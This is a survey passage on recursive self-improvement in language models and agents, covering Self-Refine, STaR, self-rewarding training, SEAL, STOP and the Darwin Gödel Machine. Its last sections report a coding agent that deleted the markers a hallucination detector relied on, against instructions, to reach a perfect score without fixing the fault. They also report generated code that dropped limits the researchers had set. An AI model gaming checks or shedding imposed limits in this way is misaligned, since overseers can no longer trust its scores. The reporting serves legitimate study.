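In a 100-step run, the score rose from 0.877 to 0.920 at step 4, then did not improve for almost 60 steps. At step 63, the hyper agent changed its own instructions to require a systematic check of earlier edits for new ideas. It also told the other agent to give the optimizer a local search and information about its own progress. The score rose to 0.971. In a longer final test, the finished optimizer averaged 0.967, compared with 0.894 for the best human-designed optimizer.

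The starting version of the optimizer already worked, despite the phrase "from zero" in the paper's subtitle. It scored 0.883 in the final test, better than seven of the eight human-designed rivals. The change at step 63 is more interesting, because the hyper agent edited its own instructions just before the largest gain. But by then the system could also draw on 62 earlier attempts, and a single run can't show whether the edit or those attempts led to the gain.

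*Escher-Loop* (2026) tests more directly whether this kind of search produces a better searcher. It evolves solutions to tasks alongside the agents that improve those solutions. The researchers froze the best evolved agent and used it to replace the hand-written one in OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The evolved agent often did better on two of the three tasks but worse on the third. On every task, it failed to beat the best score of the full system, in which the agents kept changing along with the solutions.

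## Language models that correct and retrain on their own answers

AlphaEvolve and similar systems use a language model to edit programs, but the model stays the same. A language model can also work on its own answers. In one kind of loop, the model criticises and rewrites a single answer, but this does not make it better at the next question. In another, developers retrain the model on answers that passed a filter, so the change stays in its weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the model as slower but more lasting than changes to the scaffold.

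### Rewriting a single answer

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model write an answer, write feedback on it, and then rewrite it, up to four times. The same model was therefore both proposer and evaluator. Only the answer changed, not the model's weights or the researchers' instructions. In one example, the first answer was a program that added the numbers from 1 to *N* one at a time. The model's feedback included the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2, which gives the sum directly, and the rewritten program used it.

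The method improved GPT-4's results on all seven tasks in the study, usually by a wide margin. But later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that every model tested scored lower after reviewing its answers to reasoning problems and trying again.

| Task | Model | First answer | After self-correction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
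| Replying in a conversation | GPT-4 | 25.4% | 74.6% | Madaan and colleagues |
| Using 20–30 given words in a text | GPT-4 | 15.0% | 45.0% | Madaan and colleagues |
| Making a program faster | GPT-4 | 27.3% | 36.0% | Madaan and colleagues |
| School maths problems | GPT-4 | 92.9% | 93.1% | Madaan and colleagues |
| School maths problems | GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | Huang and colleagues |
| School maths problems | Llama 2 | 62.0% | 36.5% | Huang and colleagues |
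| Common-sense questions | GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 41.8% | Huang and colleagues |

The first row gives the share of comparisons in which judges preferred each version, and the others measure success at the task.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both used the same set of maths problems, and neither found a worthwhile gain on them. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the feedback, because ChatGPT said everything looked good when it reviewed its own work on 94% of the problems. Huang and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 changed a maths answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. GPT-3.5's maths score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% if the researchers used the known answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right, but the model isn't needed to find answers that are already known.

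Some of Self-Refine's other gains came from the wording of its instructions. In the task with 20–30 given words, the first instruction did not clearly require the model to use all of them, but the feedback step had it identify any that were missing. Self-correction raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to use every word to the first instruction, the first answer scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

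The gains in conversation are harder to dismiss. People preferred the refined reply to every one of four separate first drafts, so the benefit did not come only from having more attempts. A model may be able to detect a dull reply even if it can't detect a wrong calculation. Huang and colleagues accept that self-correction can improve style and safety, and limit their conclusion to reasoning.

Even where rewriting helped, the gains shrank with each round. In the given-words task, the average score over three models rose from 29.0 to 40.3, then 46.7, then 49.7, so each gain was about half the one before. The loop also needed a fairly capable model. The weaker Vicuna-13B could write first drafts but often repeated them unchanged, even when the researchers gave it good feedback. The stronger models were worse at evaluating answers than at rewriting them. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures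 and blamed wrong feedback for 94% of them and poor rewriting for 6%.

These results are for 2023 models, which are far weaker than today's, but there are signs that the difficulty persists in newer models. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "self-correction blind spot" in language models. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, gains from rewriting usually level off within a few rounds, models often fail to correct an error even when shown where it is, and faulty reflection can strengthen a false belief.

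Developers have meanwhile trained "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps and often catch mistakes in them. Much of that training rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check. The newer models therefore learned much of their skill at self-correction from an outside evaluator's feedback, which the models in Huang and colleagues' experiments lacked.

### STaR: training on reasoning that reaches the right answer

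An early system of this second kind, in which the improvement lasts, was the Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, and a large set of questions with known answers but no worked solutions. The loop runs as follows:

1. The researchers show the model about ten worked examples.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question.
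3. A program compares the answer with the known one and keeps the reasoning only if they match.
4. For each question the model got wrong, it receives the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The program keeps this reasoning too, without the hint, if it ends in the right answer.
5. The researchers train the original GPT-J on everything the program kept, and the new model starts again at step 2.

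The weights change, while the questions, known answers and training method stay fixed. Because each round retrains the original model, damage to the weights in one round does not carry over to the next. Bad reasoning can still carry over indirectly, since the damaged model generates the next round's training data.

GPT-J at first got less than 1% of two-digit sums right. It reached 32% after one round, and after 16 rounds it scored 89.5% on sums of one to five digits. Without the hints, the model generally had to become good at sums of one length before it made progress on the next. This is clear evidence that the gains built on each other, since the model used its skill at shorter sums to produce the training data for longer ones.

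On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-J's score rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after training on the answers alone. On school maths, GPT-J improved only from 3.1% to 10.7% in 46 rounds. By the end, the program had kept GPT-J's reasoning for just 28.7% of the training problems. The model learned nothing directly from the rest because it could not reach the correct answers even with a hint.

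Zelikman and colleagues ran the common-sense experiment until the scores stopped rising. They also found that a starting model can be too crude, since GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get the loop started even in arithmetic. A model can begin with very few right answers, as GPT-J did on two-digit sums, but it must sometimes reach the right answer by reasoning.

The evaluator checks only the answers, not the reasoning, so it sometimes accepts bad reasoning that ends in a right answer. On a question with five choices, a random guess is right one time in five, and the program then keeps the reasoning that came before it, even if it is nonsense. When the researchers made the model's output more random to collect more right answers, more of those answers rested on bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

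*EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR-style training often harms calibration, the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right. For example, a model is badly calibrated if it is 90% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time. This could matter in a longer loop, because an overconfident model evaluates its own work poorly.

### When the model is its own judge

STaR needs questions with known answers, but a task like "write a polite reply to this complaint" has no answer key. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model grade its own answers instead. They first trained the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on 3,200 examples written by people and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer.

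In each round, a separate, fixed model wrote new requests. The model being trained wrote four answers to each request, graded every answer three times on a five-point scale, and averaged the grades. The researchers then trained it to make the highest-graded answer more likely and the lowest-graded one less likely. This training changed both how the model answered and how it graded, but the grading instructions stayed the same.

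The researchers had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The model also became a slightly better judge of answers, although it saw no new examples of grading. It agreed with human rankings of pairs of answers 78.7% of the time at first, then 80.4%, then 81.7%. This is a small instance of recursive self-improvement, because a better judge selects better training data for the next round.

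Some of the improvement may have come from exploiting the evaluator's tendency to give longer answers higher grades, since the average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds. But when the researchers compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, they found the same upward trend. The model gained little in reasoning, however, and its score on school maths problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes that earlier versions did poorly in mathematics, and has the model grade each step of a solution separately.

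Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran their method for four rounds on a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, alongside a version in which the model also judges its own judgments and trains on the better ones. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports three rounds of self-judged training in which the model answered the same requests each round. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length in every row except the first.

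| Experiment | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B (Yuan and colleagues) | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% | – | – |
| Self-rewarding, Llama 3 8B (*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*) | 22.9% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| The same, with judgments of judgments | 22.9% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Self-judged, same requests each round (*Bootstrapping Language Models*) | – | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% | – |

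Ordinary self-rewarding barely helped in the fourth round, and with repeated requests the third round made the model worse. Training the judge as well kept the model improving, but four rounds are too few to show how long that would last.

Theory gives one reason to expect self-training to have a limit. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which an answer's reward is the probability the model already assigns to it. Training then makes the model's most probable answers even more likely. This helps if those answers are usually good and the model does not always produce them, but it cannot teach the model a fact it has not already learned.

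### The gap between answering and judging

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a way to measure how much a model can gain from its own judgment. Their generation–verification gap, in its simplest form, is:

*gap = accuracy of the answers the judge keeps − accuracy of all the answers*

Suppose a model answers a maths problem ten times and is right four times, so its accuracy is 40%. It then judges its own answers and keeps three of the four right ones and two of the six wrong ones. Three of the five kept answers are right, which is 60%, so the gap between the kept answers and the full set is 20 points. If training makes the model answer just like the kept examples, its accuracy will rise to 60%.

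More generally, let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The accuracy of the kept answers is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

which is higher than *p* exactly when *a* is greater than *b*. A common summary is that a model must judge better than it answers, but this is a little too strict. If a model is right 90% of the time and accepts 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, it is a much worse judge than solver. Its filtered answers are still 93% right. The judge does have to favour right answers over wrong ones, and a judge that accepts both equally often adds nothing.

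The same example shows why such a loop can stop early. After the first round, 40% of the model's answers are still wrong, but all of them are of the kind its judge accepted. If the judge is consistent, it will now accept every answer, so the gap is zero and the model's accuracy stays at 60%.

Song and colleagues similarly found that, on school maths problems, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. The answers also became less varied. A single attempt was more likely to be right, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right fell. The models had probably settled on wrong answers to some problems they had occasionally got right before. Part of the first round's improvement came from learning to give the answer in the required format, which can make self-improvement look larger than it is.

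The gap also depends on the task. For trivia questions it was below one point for every model shown, since checking who won a battle requires the same knowledge as answering. On small four-by-four sudoku puzzles, a Qwen2 model with 72 billion weights solved 8.8%, and 25.8% of its filtered answers were right. The versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained essentially nothing, even though a finished grid is much easier to check than to produce. The smallest models also failed to gain on maths problems with nearly every method of judging.

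This weakens the case for bootstrapping from a crude language model that judges its own answers. A weak model may be unable to check an answer even where checking is easier than inventing one. A crude proposer has much better prospects with an outside evaluator, such as the few lines of ordinary code that can check a Sudoku grid perfectly. In the experiments where one model judged another's answers, stronger judges produced larger gaps.

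### Training without a filter

If developers skip the filter, the model can deteriorate. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. Rare material disappeared first, and the later models' output became narrower and less like the original data.

Chance alone can start this process. Suppose one article in a thousand mentions a certain rare bird, and a model has learned this exact rate and writes 1,000 articles to train its successor. There is about a 37% chance that none of them mentions the bird. The successor then never learns of it, and neither does any later model if each one learns only from the one before.

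*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replied that this setup is unusually harsh, because each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. When the researchers kept the original data and added the synthetic data to it, the models no longer collapsed. The articles about the bird stay in the collection, so every new model can learn from them.

Synthetic text can still be harmful when the original data is kept. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* cites findings that even a small share of synthetic data can contribute to collapse, and that larger models are also susceptible. In self-improvement loops, though, collapse is mostly a risk of careless design. STaR filters its data and restarts from the original model in every round, and the self-rewarding experiments use a weaker filter. Even with a filter, Song and colleagues measured a loss of variety, which is a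 milder problem of the same kind.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

STaR and self-rewarding models learn to give better answers. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that trains a model to write better material for its own training, much as a student learns to take more useful notes.

In SEAL, a language model reads a passage and writes notes listing the passage's implications. If the passage states that a bridge opened in 1932 at twice its budget, the notes might include that the bridge cost more than planned. SEAL trains a copy of the model on these notes, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the text. It tries five sets of notes for each of 50 passages, and trains the model to write more notes like those that helped the copy most on the questions.

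The model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with no training on the passage and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding notes it wrote before being trained to write them raised this to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write notes, it reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it achieved with notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

SEAL comes closer to recursive self-improvement than STaR does, because the model gets better at producing the next change to its own weights. The evaluator is a set of questions with known answers that comes with each passage, so the loop cannot yet run on ordinary text. The questions, the prompt asking for implications and the training method all stay fixed. Returns diminished after the second round. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model had quickly settled on a style of notes that breaks a passage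 into simple facts.

In a second experiment, a very small model with 1 billion weights chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, for example by adding rotated copies or changing the learning rate. Its choices led to a correct answer 20% of the time before SEAL's training and 72.5% afterwards. The researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, chosen because the model could solve them with the right settings. A human-designed method solved all eight, so the model was learning to find settings that people already knew.

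SEAL is also a partial exception to Scott Alexander's point that improvements, unlike neutrons, do not disappear. As the model trained on successive passages, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually declined, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Weight updates can overwrite what the model learned earlier, whereas repairing one function in a scaffold usually leaves the others intact. Zweiger and colleagues had not trained the model to retain old knowledge, and they suggest penalising it for forgetting. Testing is also slow, because each set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate.

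A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), points out that a model's edit to itself could in principle be any code, including code that rewrites its scaffold. Because this range is so large, both SEAL and the follow-up let the model choose only training data and training settings.

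## STOP: one improvement loop run with a strong and two weaker models

Since a scaffold is ordinary code, a language model can rewrite it directly. Researchers at Microsoft and Stanford University had GPT-4 rewrite a scaffold designed to improve programs, including its own code. They then ran the same loop with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the scaffold got better with GPT-4 and worse with the other two. The experiment was small, but it is an unusually direct test of how capable a model must be to improve the scaffold it runs in.

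### An improver that works on itself

In STOP, an improver is a scaffold that takes a program, a way to score it and access to a language model, and returns what should be a better program. The researchers wrote the first improver, a very simple one called the seed improver. It asks the model for several better versions of the program, scores them and returns the best. If the program sorts a list of names and is scored on speed, the model might produce one version that crashes, two that are no faster and one that takes half the time. The seed improver would return the fastest version.

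To let an improver work on its own code, the researchers needed a score for improvers. They call it the meta-utility:

*û*(*I*) = (1/*n*) · Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*))

*I* is the improver and *L* is the language model. Each of the *n* practice tasks has a starting program *s* and a scoring function *u*. *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*) is the program the improver makes from *s*, and Σ adds up these programs' scores across the tasks. An improver's meta-utility is therefore the average score of the programs it has worked on. If five programs score 50%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 80% after an improver has worked on them, its meta-utility is 64%.

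The loop then repeats one step:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

Here *t* is the round number, and *I*₀ is the seed improver. In each round, the current improver takes its own code as the program to improve and the meta-utility as the score. The program it returns becomes the improver for the next round. Only the improver's code changes, while the model's weights, the practice tasks and the meta-utility stay fixed.

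The code that picks the best candidate is part of the improver, so the loop can change that code too. No outside step compares the new improver with the old one and restores the old one if it was better. Scoring a candidate improver also takes many model calls, because it means running the improver on the practice tasks. A single round took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4.

### Results with the three models

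The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits, and its label is 1 if a hidden set of positions contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. If the hidden positions are the second, fifth and ninth, a string with 1s in the second and ninth but not the fifth has the label 0. A few of the labels are wrong. A program sees 100 labelled strings and has two seconds to predict the labels of 20 new ones. Guessing would get about half of them right.

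The practice set was five copies of this one task, because the model's answers vary between attempts. The researchers then tested each improver on 50 instances that the loop had not used. They ran the whole process five times with GPT-4 and 25 times with the weaker models.

The seed improver's programs scored 61% on average with GPT-4 and 65% with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 started lower mainly because it wrote more ambitious programs, such as one that trained a small neural network, and these often ran out of time. GPT-4's mean score rose over the first three rounds. GPT-3.5's mean fell, and only three of its 25 runs (12%) improved by at least 3%.

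GPT-3.5 usually proposed reasonable changes but implemented them too simply or incorrectly. When most of its candidates did harm, the loop sometimes selected an improver that accidentally returned every program unchanged, because it at least did no damage. That improver also returned its own code unchanged, so improvement stopped. Mixtral's scores fell more slowly than GPT-3.5's, partly because it changed little. Many of its edits only reworded the prompt, improved the documentation or stored results for reuse.

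GPT-4's most common idea was beam search, which keeps the best few versions and tries to improve each of them. It also proposed improving a program one function at a time, and simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse version early on to avoid getting stuck. Researchers published several similar scaffolds only after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, so GPT-4 probably did not copy them. Many of its other proposals were poor. Some changed random characters in a program, which almost always breaks it, as EURISKO's early edits did. Some of the generated code also dropped limits the researchers had set.

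### Transfer to other tasks

While the improver rewrote itself, the model saw the improver's code but not the parity puzzle, so it could not tailor the code to that puzzle. To test whether the gains were general, Zelikman and colleagues ran one of the better improvers after four rounds, unchanged, on five new tasks.

| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
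|---|---|---|---|
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (total weight, not a percentage) | 0 | 587.2 | 742.7 |
| Parity without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

In 3SAT, a program has a hundredth of a second to find true-or-false values for 50 variables that satisfy 200 conditions at once. In maxcut, it divides a network's nodes into two groups to maximize the total weight of the connections between them.

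The improved improver scored highest on every task, but by very different margins. It samples candidates from the model at three temperatures (settings for how random the output is), records their scores and adjusts the temperatures. Part of its advantage may come from trying more candidates. The researchers chose it for its results on the parity puzzle, so the table is fair evidence that the improvement transfers to other tasks, but it doesn't show what a typical run would produce.

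The paper also proves a limit on how far an improver's practice score can mislead. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every improver of up to *l* characters has a practice average within *ε* of its true average on tasks of the same kind, where

*ε* = √((*l* ln *k* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*)

and *k* is the number of different characters available. For improvers of up to 1,000 characters and an alphabet of 100, an error below 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would require about 460,000 practice tasks. STOP used five copies of one task, so the transfer test is much better evidence than the theorem.

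### Why progress need not be steady

GPT-4's average rose, but an individual run could get worse from one round to the next. Scores vary by chance, and the meta-utility measures how well an improver improves other programs, which is not quite the same as how well it improves itself.

One of GPT-3.5's strategies, for example, was to replace text at random, with a low probability for each line. This did little harm to the short programs in the practice tasks but damaged the longer improver. If each line has a 2% chance of damage, a ten-line program stays intact 82% of the time, but a 100-line program only 13% of the time.

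Zelikman and colleagues describe a score that would measure both abilities. Computing it starts with tossing a biased coin. On heads, the current version works on a practice task. On tails, it rewrites itself and the coin is tossed again. If heads comes up a quarter of the time, each score takes four runs on average. They used the simpler score because this one takes more computation.

GPT-4's later changes were generally less inventive than its early ones, and many only refined an existing idea. One exception came in a ten-round run, where the seventh change made the improver start alternating between cautious and adventurous requests.

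The paper also reports no run in which the seed improver did all the rewriting, so its results don't show how much it helped to have each new improver write the next. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) made that comparison with newer coding agents that revise their own code over ten generations. When each new agent made the next revision, the final agents built on DeepSeek models solved 86.7% of 120 programming problems on average, up from 81.7%. When the original agent made every revision, they solved 83.8%. Agents built on GPT models started at 75.0% and ended at 76.2% when each new agent made the next revision, compared with 74.6% when the original agent made them all. Letting each new agent make the next revision gave better results with both sets of models, but only by two to four problems, which could be chance.

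### How much ability is enough

STOP is evidence that a model can be too weak to run this loop, but testing three models is not enough to locate a threshold. The parity puzzle was also very small, with only 1,024 possible sets of positions, so a program can check them all. GPT-4's weights never changed, so any further gains had to come from better ways of using the same model.

The design made the weaker models' results worse because it had no outside step to restore the previous improver when a new one scored lower. With that step, GPT-3.5 would probably have stayed about level instead of declining.

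*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a case in which a weak model rejected its own bad change. Models from one family edited their own weights and tested the results on robot tasks. The model with 4 billion weights withdrew its edit after 14 of 15 paired tests clearly counted against it. The model with 2 billion weights failed because it completed only 7.8% of its first attempts, too few for a test to detect any change. Of the four sizes tried, only the largest, with 27 billion weights, found an edit worth keeping.

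*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), the closest recent parallel to STOP, suggests that the level of ability needed is not fixed. Xu gave four models the same 49-line scaffold. In each of five rounds, a model attempted 60 tasks, read the records and scores, and edited the scaffold that it was running in. Xu accepted any new version that ran and passed a few technical checks, without testing whether it scored higher than the old one. The table gives average scores on tasks the models had not seen during the rounds.

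| Model | Starting scaffold | After five rounds | Scaffold built by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | 54.8% |

Luna is far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023, yet it made its own scaffold much worse. In the first round, it added code that deleted old messages when a conversation grew too long. Some of those messages contained information it still needed, so its attempts took longer. Luna misclassified the longer attempts as pointless repetition and, over the next three rounds, cut the stored history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000.

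GLM-5.3-Flash's gain was small enough to be chance, but the model did much better when the fault was obvious. In a later stage, nearly all of its practice tasks with images ran out of time. After it added a tool for viewing images, its score on such tasks rose by 17 points. How capable a model must be to improve itself therefore depends on how hard the fault is to identify.

Weak models may be better at proposing scaffold changes than at using them. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) tested these abilities separately in seven models. Scaffold updates written by Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, helped about as much as those written by Claude Opus 4.6. But weak models gained little from updates, because they often failed to use the new parts of the scaffold or to follow them properly. STOP used the same model for both jobs, so some of GPT-3.5's trouble may have come from carrying out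 better strategies rather than finding them.

A small model can also succeed if the loop keeps its best results. In *Generalizable Heuristic Generation Through LLMs with Meta-Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built on STOP's idea but kept the ten best optimizers found so far and ten candidate solutions for each task. Their main experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small model. For routes through 1,000 cities, their method came within 1.5% of the shortest possible route, compared with about 2.7% for similar systems whose search procedure people had fixed in advance. In a separate comparison, the more advanced o1-mini did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini on routes of this size. Keeping one candidate solution instead of ten roughly doubled the excess over the shortest route, from 1.7% to 3.3%.

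Studies of models that learn from their own reasoning are similarly mixed. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a "capability threshold", based on a model with 1 billion weights that often turned right answers into wrong ones when it revised them. A model with 4 billion weights taught itself to do better on logic puzzles with two or three characters, but could not progress to puzzles with six to eight without being given the correct answers. The paper also cites other researchers' successes with models of 1.5 and 3 billion weights, and suggests that the threshold may depend heavily on the subject and the model family.

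## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a coding agent that edits its own code

STOP always replaced its improver with the newest one, so a bad round could damage every round after it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that instead keeps every working version of a coding agent and can return to any of them. The agent edits its own scaffold, and the loop scores each new version on programming tasks. The name adds Darwin to Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel machine because the loop replaces proofs with test scores and develops many lines of descent in parallel.

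### One cycle

The starting agent was deliberately basic. It consisted of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a scaffold with two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite a whole file but not part of one.

The researchers ran the system separately on two sets of tasks. SWE-bench consists of real faults reported in Python projects, and an agent must change the project's code so that tests it can't see will pass. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in six languages, including C++ and Java. Each cycle has five steps:

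1. The system picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working version so far and its score.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It then describes one new feature that should help with programming in general, worded as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
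4. The child attempts ten tasks. If it doesn't run or can no longer edit code, the system discards it.
5. A child that passes attempts 50 more tasks and joins the archive. On SWE-bench, the most promising children then attempt another 140, which gives a more accurate score.

The parent therefore fixes its own weaknesses but does not diagnose them. Zhang and colleagues used o1 for the diagnosis because it reasoned better than the other models available to them, and they see no fundamental reason why the agent couldn't do it itself.

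Many of the useful features were ordinary programming conveniences. One child could view chosen lines of a file, and a later version could replace a specific piece of text without rewriting the rest of the file. Another version checked whether its answer was empty or changed only the project's tests, and if so, tried again. Some versions made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best.

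### Why the archive keeps weaker versions

To enter the archive, a child only has to run and be able to edit code. Without those abilities it could neither solve the tasks nor produce children of its own. On SWE-bench, 41 of the 80 children (51.3%) met this requirement. Nearly half of the changes therefore broke the agent, but only in the child copy, and the parent stayed in the archive.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a child that works but scores badly because it may be a step towards something better. For example, a new search tool might slow an agent down until a later change adds instructions on when to use it. A system that kept only immediate improvements would delete the tool before the later change could be made.

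The rule for picking parents favours high scores but also versions with few children. Each version gets a weight:

*weight* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here *a* is the share of tasks the version solved and *n* is the number of its working children. A version's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A version that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker version.

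The best SWE-bench agent descends from versions made at iterations 4 and 56 that scored lower than their own parents, so it would not exist if the archive had discarded such versions. The archive also allowed several attempts at the same idea. For example, two versions were meant to make file editing more precise. One added options to the old editing command and scored 23.3%, while the other replaced the command with one that swaps an exact piece of text and scored 40.5%. Many later improvements built on the second version.

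### Results and comparisons

The main runs lasted 80 iterations. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three variants, each with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot scores in the table are for the small set of tasks used during the search.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
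| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: the newest working version is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gain was smaller than on the selected tasks, probably because the search had picked the winning agent partly for its results on those tasks. On SWE-bench, the final agent did about as well as the best human-designed agent that had public code and results reproduced by the benchmark's maintainers. The human-designed agent solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. Some commercial agents did better.

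The archive made the largest difference. Without it, a poor version became the ancestor of every later one, and the system hardly improved on SWE-bench and did not improve at all on Polyglot.

The best test of recursive self-improvement is the variant in which the starting agent made every change. It reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, so 19 of the 30 points gained did not require the editor to get better. The full system gained another 11 points, and a larger share of its child agents worked (51.3%, compared with 32.5% in the variant), which suggests that improved agents were also better at improving agents.

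The evidence for those 11 points could be firmer. One full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the variants without self-improvement or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. The full run probably cost more partly because child agents that work are put through more tests, but the full system still used more computation. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system's run only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. That average is far enough above 28.0% that luck is an unlikely explanation for the Polyglot result.

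Some improvements also carried over to other models and tasks. The scaffold from the SWE-bench run raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% on SWE-bench and OpenAI's o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. It also raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, although that run had never used Polyglot tasks. The scaffold from the Polyglot run carried over less well. It added 4.5 points on SWE-bench and, with either of two Claude models, little more than one point on Polyglot.

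### A perfect score without the improvement

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the system to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and result. For example, it would report that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold label real tool results with special markers. A model that invents a result tends to copy the markers too, so a program searched the model's own text for them. An agent could score at most 2.

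One version scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes because it had removed the markers the detector looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent results without being detected.

Lenat protected EURISKO from this kind of trouble with a core of code that its rules could not modify. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent could not modify the detection program either, and the researchers had hidden the program from it because gaming was more frequent when the agent could see it. These protections were not enough because the detector relied on records that the agent's own code produced.

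The coding runs had a similar loophole. When o1 diagnosed a failure, it saw the hidden tests for that task, so it could have suggested a feature that contained the answer. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this. The gains on tasks and languages that the search had not used are also evidence against it.

### What stayed fixed

The weights of all the models stayed the same throughout, as did the tests, the diagnosis step and the rules for keeping versions and picking parents. Zhang and colleagues left the selection rules fixed to save computation, since they expect that searching over those rules too could take exponentially more.

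*Darwin Gödel Machine* also assumes that an agent that scores better on coding tasks is better at improving itself, since changing its own scaffold is a coding task. That is reasonable for writing a new feature, which the agent did, but less convincing for choosing which feature to write, which o1 did. The link was weaker still on Polyglot, where the score measured how well the scaffold worked with o3-mini, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the scaffold to make the next change.

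The fixed weights limited the system's performance, and ordinary progress in language models soon passed that limit. In a November 2026 experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer and inexpensive model, scored 64% on a selection of SWE-bench tasks with the system's crude starting scaffold. That is higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored after two weeks of scaffold improvement, though the comparison is rough because the task selections differ.

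### Choosing better parents and better evidence

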